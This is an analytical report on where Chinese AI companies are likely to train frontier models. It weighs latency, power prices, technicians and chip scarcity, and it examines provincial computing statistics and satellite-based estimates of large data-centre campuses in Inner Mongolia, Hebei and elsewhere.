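The chips used in one training run need to be very close together. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so the software splits each calculation among several, which have to wait for one another's partial results before continuing. These exchanges need to take microseconds (millionths of a second), and light in optical fibre travels only about 200 metres in a microsecond.

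Delays between cities are measured in milliseconds rather than microseconds. A signal takes 1.75 milliseconds to travel 350 km, roughly the length of a cable from Beijing to Ulanqab, and 7.5 milliseconds to travel 1,500 km, enough to reach the Gansu or Ningxia hub from Beijing. Suppose one round of training needs 1,000 exchanges, one after another. At five microseconds each, they add five milliseconds to the round. They would add 1.75 seconds over 350 km and 7.5 seconds over 1,500 km, and the chips would spend most of that time waiting.

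Capacity is also a problem. The links between chips must carry data fast enough that the chips don't wait too long during training, as Blablová and Rahman (2025) explain in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Nvidia's links move up to 900 gigabytes a second per chip. A 100-gigabit-per-second line between cities carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, less than one-seventieth as much, and all the chips on a campus would have to share it.

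A developer can avoid some of this by keeping a complete copy of the model at each site and exchanging updates only once per training round. But the updates for a model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, total two terabytes. Sending them over a 100-gigabit-per-second line would take 160 seconds, while a round may take only a few seconds. The developer would therefore need much faster lines, or methods that exchange updates less often.

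The engineers don't have to be nearby. They type commands and read charts, and a round trip of 3.5 milliseconds to Ulanqab or 15 to Gansu is too short for them to notice. They also rarely need to move much data. At 100 gigabits per second, a two-terabyte checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model partway through training, would take 160 seconds to send. A complete checkpoint also holds the training software's working numbers and can be several times as large, but it would still take well under an hour. Eighty terabytes of text, enough for roughly 20 trillion tokens, would take about one hour and 47 minutes.

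An executive at a large computing company, however, told Zhao, Fan and Han that sending a training dataset from east to west over the network might take months, and that companies sometimes transport hard drives instead. This could be true of a company with much more data or a slower line. Ten petabytes of video, for example, would take about three months at 10 gigabits a second. But a company would have to send most of the data only once, and it could avoid a delay of a few months by moving the drives by truck.

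The cost of a good fibre line is a more serious objection. Zhang, Li and Wang judge the existing east–west network too small for the hub plan, and cite costs of $70,000 to $150,000 per mile for new fibre. At those rates, a new 350 km line would cost $15 million to $33 million, and a 1,500 km line $65 million to $140 million. A developer might recover the cost of the shorter line within a year if its electricity price halved. Recovering the cost of the longer line could take more than three years, though the developer might be able to rent capacity on someone else's line instead.

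Companies seem to reason in a similar way. In 2023 UCloud told the *Securities Daily*, a Chinese financial newspaper, that it used its site in Qingpu, Shanghai, for core and urgent work, and Ulanqab for customers who cared more about cost than delay. Caixin reports that companies often train models in the west and keep data centres for applications in the east, and that Tencent is building its largest AI computing centre in Ningxia for the cheap power. This is some evidence that developers will train far from home, but it doesn't link any particular frontier model to a western site.

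### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

In reinforcement learning, generating a model's attempts at tasks is much the same computation as answering users. A developer could update the model on one campus and generate the attempts on chips in other cities. A batch of a million attempts, each 10,000 tokens long, would be 40 gigabytes of text at four bytes per token, which a 100-gigabit-per-second line can carry in just over three seconds. Sending the updated two-terabyte model back to each site takes 160 seconds. If a batch takes half an hour to generate, this delay is tolerable, and the remote chips could keep working with a slightly outdated copy in the meantime.

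The chips don't all have to be the same kind either. Many Chinese teams use Huawei's Ascend chips for inference and save their limited supply of Nvidia chips for large training runs, according to Blablová and Rahman. Presumably the Ascend chips could also generate attempts for reinforcement learning. Users ask most of their questions during the day, so a company could use the same chips for inference in the afternoon and reinforcement learning at night.

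Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell where a company trains its models. If a western data centre ran a model overnight to generate attempts at mathematics problems, almost anyone outside the company would take it for an inference site, but it would be doing part of the frontier training. As reinforcement learning takes up more of the computing that goes into a model, at least some of the training is more likely to happen in a western hub. This shift is much weaker evidence of where the company does its pre-training.

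### Who has to live near the chips

Researchers can design, start and monitor a training run from an office in Beijing or Hangzhou. Technicians need to live near the training centre because they have to replace broken chips and cables and keep the power and cooling running. When one machine fails during a large run, thousands of chips may have to stop and go back to the last checkpoint, so good technicians are worth much more to the centre than their wages suggest.

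Irene and Nick doubt that remote hubs could find enough of them. They cite a survey in which 87.5% of data-centre staff were in North, East and South China. The figures come from Beijing Jinhanhua Technology's *2021 Report of China Data Center Development* (2021), which is based on 1,854 questionnaires collected between March and November 2021:

| Region | Share of staff | Hubs it contains |
|---|---|---|
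| North China | 37.9% | Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, Inner Mongolia |
| East China | 32.4% | Yangtze River Delta |
| South China | 17.2% | Guangdong's part of its hub |
| North-west | 3.9% | Gansu, Ningxia |
| South-west | 3.6% | Guizhou, Chengdu-Chongqing |
| Central China | 3.2% | None |
| North-east | 1.9% | None |

The survey's North China region includes Inner Mongolia along with Beijing, Tianjin, Hebei and Shanxi. The 87.5% therefore includes one of the four western hubs, and the survey doesn't show how many of the northern staff worked there. It does support the view that Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou were short of experienced people. But the survey wasn't a census, and most of China's data centres were in the east at the time, so most of the staff would have been there too. Where the staff worked may be as much a result of where data centres were built as a reason for building them there.

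In the same survey, 34.6% of respondents said operations staff were hard to recruit, more than for any other type of job. Employers found only 5.8% of their recruits through universities, because new graduates took a long time to train and might then leave for a competitor. A new site in Qingyang would probably have to bring in experienced technicians from elsewhere for its first few years.

The company could easily afford to pay them more. ChinaTalk assumes 500 staff for its 400-megawatt centre, at about $22,000 a year each. A quarter of those staff would cost $2.75 million a year, so doubling their pay would take less than 7% of the $42 million saved on electricity. Higher pay may not solve the problem by itself, however. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told Caixin that a lack of local teams can stop western data centres from using their computing efficiently. Since a little lost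 time is enough to cancel the electricity savings, this could easily matter more than the price of power.

The shortage is probably less severe in Inner Mongolia now. Hohhot has trained more than 20,000 people for the computing industry, and many have stayed, according to 廉. The city has an interest in reporting a large number, and the article doesn't explain what the training involved. In Ulanqab, UCloud hired a local graduate nearly ten years ago, while it was still building its data centre, and she still works there. Specialists from Beijing can also make a day trip there by train, which isn't practical for Zhongwei or Gui'an.

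### Why scarce chips favour a few large sites

Advanced chips are harder for Chinese developers to get than land or electricity. According to Blablová and Rahman, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, most of them versions it had weakened to comply with US export rules. They thought domestic supply was too small for leading models, partly because dozens of developers shared it. ChinaTalk attributes a 25% cut in Tencent's capital spending to the company's lack of access to chips. These figures are from 2024 and 2025, and the supply of Chinese chips has probably grown since.

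A developer with 50,000 good chips has strong reasons to keep them together, because a pre-training run that needs all of them is hard to split across ten sites with 5,000 each. Those ten sites may serve users just as well as a single large one. The developer would also want the chips where power is reliable and experienced technicians can repair them quickly, since it may not be able to buy replacements. This favours established data-centre areas over new ones, whether in the east or the west.

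Scarcity can also have the opposite effect, because a company that can't buy enough chips may rent them wherever another company has installed them, including in a half-empty western data centre or abroad. But many of the spare chips in China are probably of little use for a frontier training run. Zhao, Qin and Fan report that the average AI data centre uses less than 30% of its chips' capacity, and that fewer than 5% of centres do much model training. Spare capacity spread across many small centres would be more useful for inference, or for generating attempts in reinforcement learning.

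### Predictions for the three questions

| Consideration | In any hub? | In a western hub? | Near the developer's staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity price | Slightly more likely | Slightly more likely, with little reason to go beyond Inner Mongolia | Only by chance |
| Power, land and permits | More likely | More likely where the eastern grid is full | Less likely for very large sites |
| Latency | No prediction | Possible for a whole run, and easier still for part of reinforcement learning | Unnecessary |
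| Technicians | More likely | Likely only in Inner Mongolia | Likely near other data centres, which may be far from the researchers |
| Scarce chips | More likely, in a few large sites | Possible where large, well-run sites exist | No strong prediction |

For a company in Beijing, nearly every factor favours the area between Zhangjiakou and Ulanqab. It has cheap power, a fast connection to the capital and many existing data centres, and an engineer can visit and return the same day. Datong, which is outside the hubs, has most of the same advantages, so the company might train there instead. Zhao, Qin and Fan found that large data-centre investment had already gone most consistently to well-connected places near big markets, and named Zhangjiakou and Ulanqab as examples.

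The prediction is less clear for Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent, because no western hub is close to Hangzhou, Shanghai or Shenzhen. They would probably train near home while they could get enough power there, and then choose Inner Mongolia over Gansu or Ningxia. Guizhou might be a reasonable second choice for Tencent, because it is much closer to Shenzhen. If several developers are doing their largest pre-training runs in Qingyang or Zhongwei, this reasoning is missing something important, perhaps subsidies or the influence of officials.

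## What provincial statistics of capacity and use show

Official statistics suggest that Hebei and Inner Mongolia have an unusually large share of China's AI computing, as expected if Beijing's AI companies want cheap power within reach of their engineers. But these statistics mostly measure how fast the installed machines could run, which is weak evidence of what they are used for.

### What the 2025 ranking measures

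Irene and Nick base their map of China's computing on data published in 2025 by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. The top ten provinces and cities, in order, are Hebei, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Irene and Nick read this as showing where China's chips are, and conclude that the west has only a handful of data centres, which serve the inference needs of a thinly populated region.

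CAICT ranks provinces on "comprehensive computing power", a composite score, so the list is probably not a count of chips, racks or calculations. *河北智算，全国第一！* (米 and 宋, 2026) lists the score's components as computing, data storage, network capacity and local environment, so a province could score well with fairly few AI chips. CAICT's 2026 edition also credits Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong with strength in developing large models, and Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Guangdong with good networks, according to Securities Times' *《2026综合算力全景分析》发布，算力产业正由规模扩张迈向体系化发展阶段*.

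At the end of 2025, Jiangsu had 88.3 exaflops of computing, of which 65.5 were AI computing, as 聂 (2026) reports in *江苏算力规模位居全国前列*. Guizhou, one place below Jiangsu in the ranking, had passed 150 exaflops, over 90% of it AI computing, according to Xinhua's *China's "digital valley" reports computing power surge in 2025* (2026). Guizhou therefore had about twice as much AI computing as Jiangsu. These totals don't compare perfectly with the ranking, because Guizhou's computing nearly tripled during 2025 and the ranking presumably used data from earlier in the year.

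Gansu's absence from the top ten is also odd for a ranking of chips, since its Qingyang cluster alone had over 50 exaflops by August 2025, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025). The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) ranks the province second on the composite index, while Irene and Nick rank it third. Their list may come from another edition of the index or from one component of the score.

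CAICT's 2026 report is more useful because it gives AI computing separately. It lists Hebei as having 556.1 exaflops in use and 2.504 million standard racks, the most of both in the country. Its national totals for June 2026 are 2,185 exaflops at 16-bit precision and 15.56 million racks. If the Hebei figures are for the same month, the province had 25% of China's AI computing and 16% of its racks.

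Irene and Nick are right about Hebei, and this matters more than the rest of the ranking. Hebei surrounds Beijing and has 88 large computing centres in operation. Its officials have promoted data centres in Zhangjiakou and Langfang. The operator Range (润泽) started in Langfang in 2009 and now runs 13 AI data-centre buildings there.

They are wrong about the west, or at least about two of its four hubs. These are the latest figures for each place, in exaflops:

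| Place | Date | All computing | AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebei | June 2026 | Not given | 556 |
| Inner Mongolia | August 2026 | 363 | Not given |
| Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia | October 2026 | 190 | Over 171 |
| Guizhou | August 2026 | 176 | Over 158 |
| Jiangsu | December 2025 | 88 | 66 |
| Qingyang, in Gansu | August 2025 | Over 50 | Not given |

Inner Mongolia has less than 2% of China's people, too few to need this much inference. Guizhou Daily's *算力向西 活力奔涌* (2026) reports that over 90% of Guizhou's customers are from other provinces, and that a dedicated line to the Guangdong area brings in model-training orders from coastal technology companies. The article names none of these companies or their models, and a provincial newspaper has an incentive to promote local industry. Still, the high share of outside customers means that Guizhou's industry mainly serves demand from elsewhere.

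### How fast the national total has grown

The provincial figures are hard to interpret without the national ones, which have risen extraordinarily fast.

| Date | AI computing, exaflops | Standard racks, millions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | 10.4 |
| June 2025 | 788 | 10.9 |
| September 2025 | About 1,050 | |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 13.7 |
| March 2026 | About 1,880 | |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 15.6 |
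| September 2026 | 2,592 | |

The March 2025 figures come from CAICT's *算力经济发展研究报告* (2025), a study of the computing industry, and the June 2025 figures from Gu's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (2025). The December figures are from the National Data Administration and appear in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The latest total is from the industry ministry. Zhou and Zhao's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026) reports that it was 146% higher than a year before, which implies the September 2025 figure. Economic Information Daily's *31省份AI产业版图浮现 梯度发展格局凸显* (2026) gives 16% growth between March and June, which implies the March 2026 figure.

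China's AI computing capacity more than tripled in the 15 months to September 2026. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a forecast by the research firm IDC of 1,037 exaflops at the end of 2025 and 2,782 in 2028. The official total exceeded the 2025 forecast by half and had nearly reached the 2028 forecast by September 2026. The number of racks is no longer a good guide to AI computing capacity. Between June 2025 and June 2026, the number of racks rose by 43%, while AI computing capacity rose by 177%.

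An independent chip count gives some reason to trust the official total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts legally imported, smuggled and Chinese-made chips, and its estimates come to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. It estimates that Chinese companies can use about another million remotely in other countries. The official total for December 2025 is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s at 16 bits. ChinaTalk compares chips at 8 bits, but most chips' performance relative to an H100 is about the same at either precision. Its estimate is very uncertain, especially for smuggling, so the close match is partly luck.

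The growth since then is harder to explain. An extra 1,000 exaflops in nine months equals about a million H100s. That is more than all the main Chinese chipmakers had sold by the time of ChinaTalk's estimate, which put their total sales at the equivalent of 904,000 H100s. Chinese factories may have expanded very quickly, or companies may have imported more chips. Officials may also be finding chips they had missed. CAICT wrote in September 2025 that traditional government statistics couldn't keep up with new computing, and that the authorities had long lacked a clear count of what existed.

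### How mixed precision inflates totals

A data centre with 10,000 H100s has a capacity of 0.67 exaflops at 32 bits, 10 at 16 bits or 20 at 8 bits. Official sources have switched between 32-bit and 16-bit figures. At the end of 2024 China had 280 exaflops of computing, of which 90 were AI computing, according to a China Daily report that the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) republished. Three months later the AI figure was 748, an increase too large to come from new chips alone. The older figure is almost certainly at 32 bits, while CAICT states that the newer one is at 16.

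Combining the two scales gives meaningless results. People's Posts and Telecommunications News describes the 748 exaflops as 35% of the national total, which implies a total of about 2,140 exaflops, over seven times the total at the end of 2024. The newspaper probably took the percentage from the 32-bit statistics and the 748 exaflops from the 16-bit ones.

Totals that combine figures measured at different precisions are harder to spot. For example, measured entirely at 32 bits, a province with 10 exaflops of ordinary servers and 10,000 H100s has 10.7 exaflops, 6% of it AI computing. If its officials count the ordinary servers at 32 bits and the H100s at 16, the total is 20 exaflops, half of it AI computing. The province's computing capacity then looks almost twice as large and far more advanced, though the hardware is the same and each figure is accurate. Provinces rarely state the precision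 behind their totals, so several of the figures above could mix precisions in this way.

The same problem affects the hub total, which should be the most useful official number. The hubs had about 174 exaflops of AI computing in early 2025. That figure can't be measured at 32-bit precision, because it would be nearly twice the 90 exaflops that the whole country had at the end of 2024. At 16-bit precision it would be 23% of the national total. That seems too low, because the hubs include Beijing, Shanghai and all of Hebei, and Hebei alone had a quarter of the country's AI computing a year later. The hub figure probably covers only the clusters, or only the data centres that report to the agency, so it doesn't show how much of China's AI computing is in a hub.

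### Inner Mongolia's share

Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, according to Xinhua. Dividing this figure by a national total wouldn't give a meaningful share because it covers all computing and has no stated precision, while the national figures cover only AI computing and are for June and September.

Trivium's 17% and China Daily's one-seventh both compare AI computing with AI computing, and they differ mostly because they use different national totals. Trivium's 277 exaflops are 17% of the total for December 2025. China Daily's 297 exaflops are one-seventh of about 2,080, roughly the national total in May 2026, so one-seventh is the better estimate for that spring. Hebei and Inner Mongolia together had nearly 40% of China's AI computing by the middle of 2026, which fits the prediction that computing for Beijing's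 companies would concentrate to the north and west of the city.

National AI computing grew by about 250% in the 18 months to September 2026, so a western region that nearly quadrupled its computing in a little under two years has roughly kept pace with the country. Its growth doesn't show that computing is moving west. Guizhou has fallen behind. Its total rose by at most 17% in the first eight months of 2026, to 176 exaflops, and it plans to reach only 190 by the end of the year, while the national total rose by 63% in nine months. Guizhou's share must be shrinking, whichever numerical precision its officials use to count exaflops, as long as they haven't changed it.

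About half of Inner Mongolia's computing capacity is in Ulanqab. According to local figures that Zhang reports, the city had 190,000 petaflops in October 2026, over 90% of it AI computing. Ulanqab is also the part of the cluster nearest Beijing, so much of this western hub's capacity is close to the capital's engineers.

### What Ulanqab's electricity use adds

Electricity use is a good check on claims about computing because it is metered. Ulanqab's 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 equal an average draw of about 490 megawatts, and the 9 billion forecast for 2026 equal about 1,030 megawatts.

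These averages include cooling and other overhead. If the sites have a PUE of 1.2, the limit for new data centres in the hubs, the computers would draw about 410 megawatts in 2025 and 860 in 2026. CAICT estimates that China's data centres used 166 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, and their consumption had been growing by about 15% a year. If that growth has continued, Ulanqab will account for about 4% of the national total in 2026.

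The electricity figures also help show which precision the city uses. At 32 bits, 190,000 petaflops would take 2.8 million H100s, which would need about 3,500 megawatts before cooling, more than three times what the city's whole industry is expected to draw. The figure must therefore be at 16 bits or fewer. At 16 bits, the AI part would take about 170,000 H100s, which would draw about 260 megawatts with cooling, or a quarter of the forecast. The true share is likely higher, because many of the chips are probably older or Chinese-made and use more electricity for the same speed.

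Ulanqab could therefore still have many ordinary servers, even though over 90% of its computing is AI computing. An ordinary server might provide 0.01 petaflops, while a server with eight H100s provides nearly eight. In a room with a hundred ordinary servers and one H100 server, AI computing would make up almost 90% of the total. The percentage shows that Ulanqab has a lot of AI chips, but not that it uses most of its buildings for AI.

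The city has enough computing power for frontier training. But companies have signed up for 109 separate computing projects in its main high-tech zone alone, and having 190,000 petaflops spread over dozens of owners is very different from having one company control them all.

### How much of the capacity is in use

Reports of idle data centres in western China have been common since 2024, but most are now out of date. They also measure different things, as do the much higher usage figures that officials have given since. Some people take the reports as proof that nobody trains anything there.

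| Date | Place | Measure | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Privately held servers, nationwide | Use of ordinary processors | Under 5% |
| About the end of 2024 | One AI centre in a western city | Racks filled | Under 50% |
| About the end of 2024 | The same centre | Use of installed servers | Under 30% |
| August 2026 | Guizhou | "Computing use rate" | Over 96% |
| September 2026 | One AI centre in Hebei | Average monthly use | Over 96% |
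| October 2026 | Ulanqab's high-tech zone | Built racks in operation | 64% |

*Tech war*, an October 2024 article by Che on a possible glut, takes the first figure from the State Information Centre, a government research body. The figure covers general-purpose processors in cloud servers, so it isn't evidence about AI chips. Che's other evidence is more relevant. Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, said that some government-backed companies had built data centres that now sat idle, and that these tended to be outside the largest cities or too small for mainstream customers. Many such projects also had tacit orders to prefer Chinese chips, and experts told Che that chips from several brands were hard to combine into clusters of more than 10,000. A half-empty centre of this sort would not help a frontier developer.

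Irene and Nick take their example of the idle western AI centre from the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*. Builders put the centre more than 20 km outside town for the cool weather, cheap land and clean energy. If its empty racks had held servers as lightly used as the rest, it would have been doing less than 15% of the work it had room for.

But the centre was tiny. It cost a little over 30 million yuan a year to run. Even if 30 million of that went on electricity at 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the average draw would be under 10 megawatts, one-fiftieth of what Ulanqab's data centres drew in 2025. The centre is a good example of wasteful local spending, and there were probably many others. By late 2024 China had nearly 150 AI computing centres in operation and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. This is weak evidence about the large sites where frontier training could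 happen.

Demand has also grown. China had 602 million generative AI users at the end of 2025, 142% more than a year earlier. The warnings of 2024 came when companies had few popular AI products to run, which was the reason Shan Zhiguang of the State Information Centre gave when he warned of a glut that April.

In November 2025 CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) reported that use of AI centres varied widely and was lowest at those led by local governments and state-owned platforms. That month, Tao found that many western sites still concentrated on storage and general-purpose computing. According to Irene and Nick, a trade newspaper under the industry ministry reported in March 2026 that some western hubs had much the same focus, and that many eastern companies were reluctant to move their work west because of latency.

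The March 2026 finding is harder to dismiss than the older ones, since AI computing had already more than doubled in a year. National capacity has grown by nearly 40% since then, but the newspaper was describing the kind of machines in these hubs, and building new AI centres doesn't remove the ordinary servers already there. By their official figures, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have mostly AI computing, which would make Gansu and Ningxia more likely to be the hubs it meant. But those figures are shares of calculations. The newspaper may have been counting buildings or servers, in which case its description might fit any of the four.

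The figures of over 96% come from people with computing to sell. Guizhou's appears in a promotional article, and Hebei's comes from the general manager of the Hebei AI Computing Centre, as TMTPost's *国家算力互联互通区域（河北）节点正式启用* (2026) reports. Neither source defines "use". It could easily mean the share of chips that customers have rented, and a rented chip may sit idle for hours until data arrives or an engineer fixes a bug. Zhao, Qin and Fan's estimate that the average AI centre used less than 30% of its chips' capacity probably uses a much stricter measure, so the apparent reversal may only reflect different definitions, and both figures could be accurate for the same centre.

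Ulanqab's racks are better evidence, because it is easier to tell whether a rack is operating. Its high-tech zone has built 720,000 racks and operates 460,000. The other 260,000 might be waiting for customers, chips or a power connection. Most of the gap is probably new construction that hasn't opened yet. Companies have another 22 projects under construction there, with nearly 30,000 workers, and they would be unlikely to keep building if they expected a third of the existing racks to stay empty for lack of demand. Hohhot, the other half of the Inner Mongolia cluster, may have more trouble getting its computing used. *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”*, a June 2026 article in a newspaper of the national statistics bureau, lists the use of computing among the things the city still has to improve.

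The highest rates of rack use are in places without a hub. Securities Times gives Shanxi, Qinghai and Xinjiang as examples, citing CAICT's 2026 report. A remote inland site can therefore fill its racks without being in an official hub.

### Why none of these statistics isolates training

An exaflop figure is a chip's rated speed multiplied by the number of chips. It stays the same whether the chips are training a frontier model, running one for users or switched off. Even a perfect record of the hours in use wouldn't show whether the chips were used for training or inference, since a company can do both on the same chips.

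The organisations that report the figures often don't know what the chips are doing either. A data-centre operator knows how many racks it has leased and how much electricity they draw. If the operator rents whole halls to a cloud company, and the cloud company rents the chips to a developer, only the developer knows what it is running. The developer has commercial reasons to keep that secret, and stronger reasons if it is using chips that the US has restricted.

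"AI computing" is also a broad category. The manager of the Hebei centre described its work as training and inference for large models, plus industrial simulation. Uniview, a Zhejiang company that makes security cameras, moved its northern subsidiary to Langfang and says it now updates its models in 30% less time. In Jiangsu, researchers at Nanjing University used a local AI centre to develop a model for designing drugs. All of this is AI development, but the statistics don't separate it from training the next DeepSeek or Qwen model.

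The government is building a system that could eventually record more. Its national platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities but can assign work to only 110,000 petaflops, about 7% of China's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. By August 2025, only ten provinces had connected their own platforms to a national one, and the rest have until 2028 (Zhu, 2025, *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*). Developers that train on their own chips have little reason to join, so these platforms may record frontier training last.

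A few local projects separate training from inference. Longyou, a county in Zhejiang, runs a public platform that uses chips in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia and other parts of the west for training, and chips in Zhejiang and Guangdong for inference. Supporters of the hub plan hoped for this division. But the whole platform has little more than 100 petaflops, equivalent to about 100 H100s, so its customers are training small models or adjusting existing ones.

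The size of a province's largest connected cluster would be a better guide to where frontier models are trained than its total capacity. According to CAICT's November 2025 report, pre-training a large general model takes a cluster of at least 10,000 chips with a speed measured in exaflops, while a few hundred petaflops are enough for inference or for training small models. Most of China's AI centres are too small for such pre-training, but their capacity still counts towards provincial totals. The National Data Administration counted 42 large AI clusters at the end of 2025, but the published summary doesn't give their locations.

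The known examples don't follow the hub map very closely. In Pinghu, on the coast between Shanghai and Hangzhou, Range has five clusters of about 10,000 chips each and 46 exaflops in operation. According to CAICT's study of the computing industry, the site supports research and development for Alibaba's cloud business and for Zhipu, now Z.AI. This may or may not include pre-training, but the site has about 70% as much AI computing capacity as the whole of Jiangsu. Another cluster, with 100,000 Chinese-made chips, began operating in 2026 in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan, which has no hub. A large cluster might not be used for training, but estimates for individual sites can at least identify the buildings where training is possible.

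## What satellite images of individual sites show

The best independent estimates of China's largest AI sites come from Epoch AI, which works mainly from satellite images. It has studied four campuses: two in Inner Mongolia, one in Zhangjiakou and one in Wuhu. The first three are north or west of Beijing, where the capital's AI companies would be expected to build, given power costs and travel times. Each of the four probably has far more than the 10,000 chips that CAICT considers the minimum for pre-training a large general model. But there is little evidence about who uses these sites, and even less about what they use them for.

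### From cooling equipment to chips

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data centre gives a rough idea of how much computing the data centre can hold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts estimate this. They find a site through news reports, company announcements or social media posts, then buy high-resolution satellite images of it. They identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and their fans, and work out each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They multiply this by the number of units to get the total cooling capacity. Some of the heat comes from lights and power supplies, so they divide the total by a factor slightly above one to get the IT power.

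Estimating a data centre's capacity from its cooling equipment can work very well. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI's analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit for the site implied. But they once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. This may be slightly optimistic, because the analysts adjusted the model to fit some of the cases they use to check it.

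The analysts then estimate the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. For an H100 this is about 1.2 kilowatts. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's rated speed at 8 bits and convert the result to H100-equivalents. They usually don't know which chips are in the building, so they infer the type from what the owner could have bought shortly before it opened.

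| Kind of evidence | Examples from the Chinese sites |
|---|---|
| Seen in the images | Cleared land, finished roofs, cooling units, moving fans, water vapour, parked cars |
| Inferred from what is seen | IT power; the date each building began operating |
| Assumed from other information | Type of chip; share of racks in use; usually, who uses the chips |

The type of chip can matter more than any error in the power estimate. The table below shows what the campus in Ulanqab could run on its estimated 221 megawatts of IT power with each of three chips.

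| Chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 280,000 | 42,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 162,000 | 123,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 180,000 | 180,000 |

The same buildings could therefore have anything from 42,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents, and they would look the same from above.

### Four large sites

The distances below are straight lines from each site to the headquarters of the company that owns or may use the chips. If the nearest city where leading AI developers are based is a different one, the distance to that city is also given.

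| Site | Hub | H100-equivalents | IT power | Distance | Likely use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | Inner Mongolia (western) | 123,000 | 221 MW | 300 km to Beijing, if ByteDance is the user | Large language models, probably including some training |
| Huawei, Horinger | Inner Mongolia (western) | 81,000 | 170 MW | 2,000 km to Shenzhen; 400 km to Beijing | Cloud computing for many customers, both training and inference |
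| Alibaba, Zhangbei | Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei (metropolitan) | 32,000 | 169 MW | 1,300 km to Hangzhou; 200 km to Beijing | Mostly inference, if the chips are H20s |
| Huawei, Wuhu | Yangtze River Delta (metropolitan) | Similar to Horinger or slightly more | Not given | 1,100 km to Shenzhen; 200 km to Hangzhou | Cloud computing for cities in the delta |

The Ulanqab campus is the best candidate for frontier training in a western hub. It belongs to VNET, which builds and leases out data centres. Builders began clearing the land in March 2024, and Epoch AI thinks one building was running by July 2025 and four by that December. It assumes each building opens three months after it looks complete, to allow time for installing equipment. VNET has said the campus is oriented towards large language models and handles requests related to training. This is more direct evidence than any known for the other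 three sites, though "related to training" could include adjusting an existing model as well as pre-training a new one.

Epoch AI names ByteDance as the possible owner and user of the chips but labels both guesses "speculative". *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), reports that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's completed data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of it. This makes ByteDance a sensible guess for any big leased campus in China, but it doesn't make the company more likely to be at Ulanqab than at another large site.

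The chip estimate for Ulanqab is also somewhat high for the available supply. Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Ulanqab would have about 18% of them and Horinger another 12%. The two sites could have this combined 30%, since Huawei owns Horinger and a very large customer may use Ulanqab. But dozens of other companies also wanted the chips, so the Ulanqab tenant may well have filled part of its space with something else.

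Horinger is the site Epoch has studied most closely. Huawei's campus there has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the north zone because it has far fewer cooling towers than the other two and so probably doesn't contain powerful AI chips. Counting buildings could therefore be misleading. The other two zones have four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power.

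There are good signs that three of the four buildings are running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports water vapour above some cooling towers, cars parked outside one building, and coloured smears around fans at all three. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves a coloured smear in the image. Local officials announced in September 2026 that the fourth building had passed a completion check, and Epoch AI expects it to open in December.

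The analysts reduce Horinger's figures to 76% of capacity, the reported share of racks in use across the whole Horinger New Area. This lowers the total for the four buildings from 286 megawatts to about 216, including 170 for the three that are running. The 76% is an average for a district with many kinds of data centre, and a new Huawei building could easily be fuller or emptier. Without the reduction, the estimate for the three running buildings would be about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. The published account of the Ulanqab estimate mentions no such reduction, so much of the apparent gap between the two campuses may come from this assumption. Cottier and Bye's 90% confidence interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger could be the larger of the two.

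Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's documents indicate that the campus has "hypernode" servers, which link many chips so closely that they can work as one machine. These servers are mainly for training and running large models, so they are evidence of serious AI work but don't show which of the two is happening. Epoch names no user, and Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves a wide range of customers. Satellite images would not show whether a company in Beijing had rented a few thousand of the chips to train a model.

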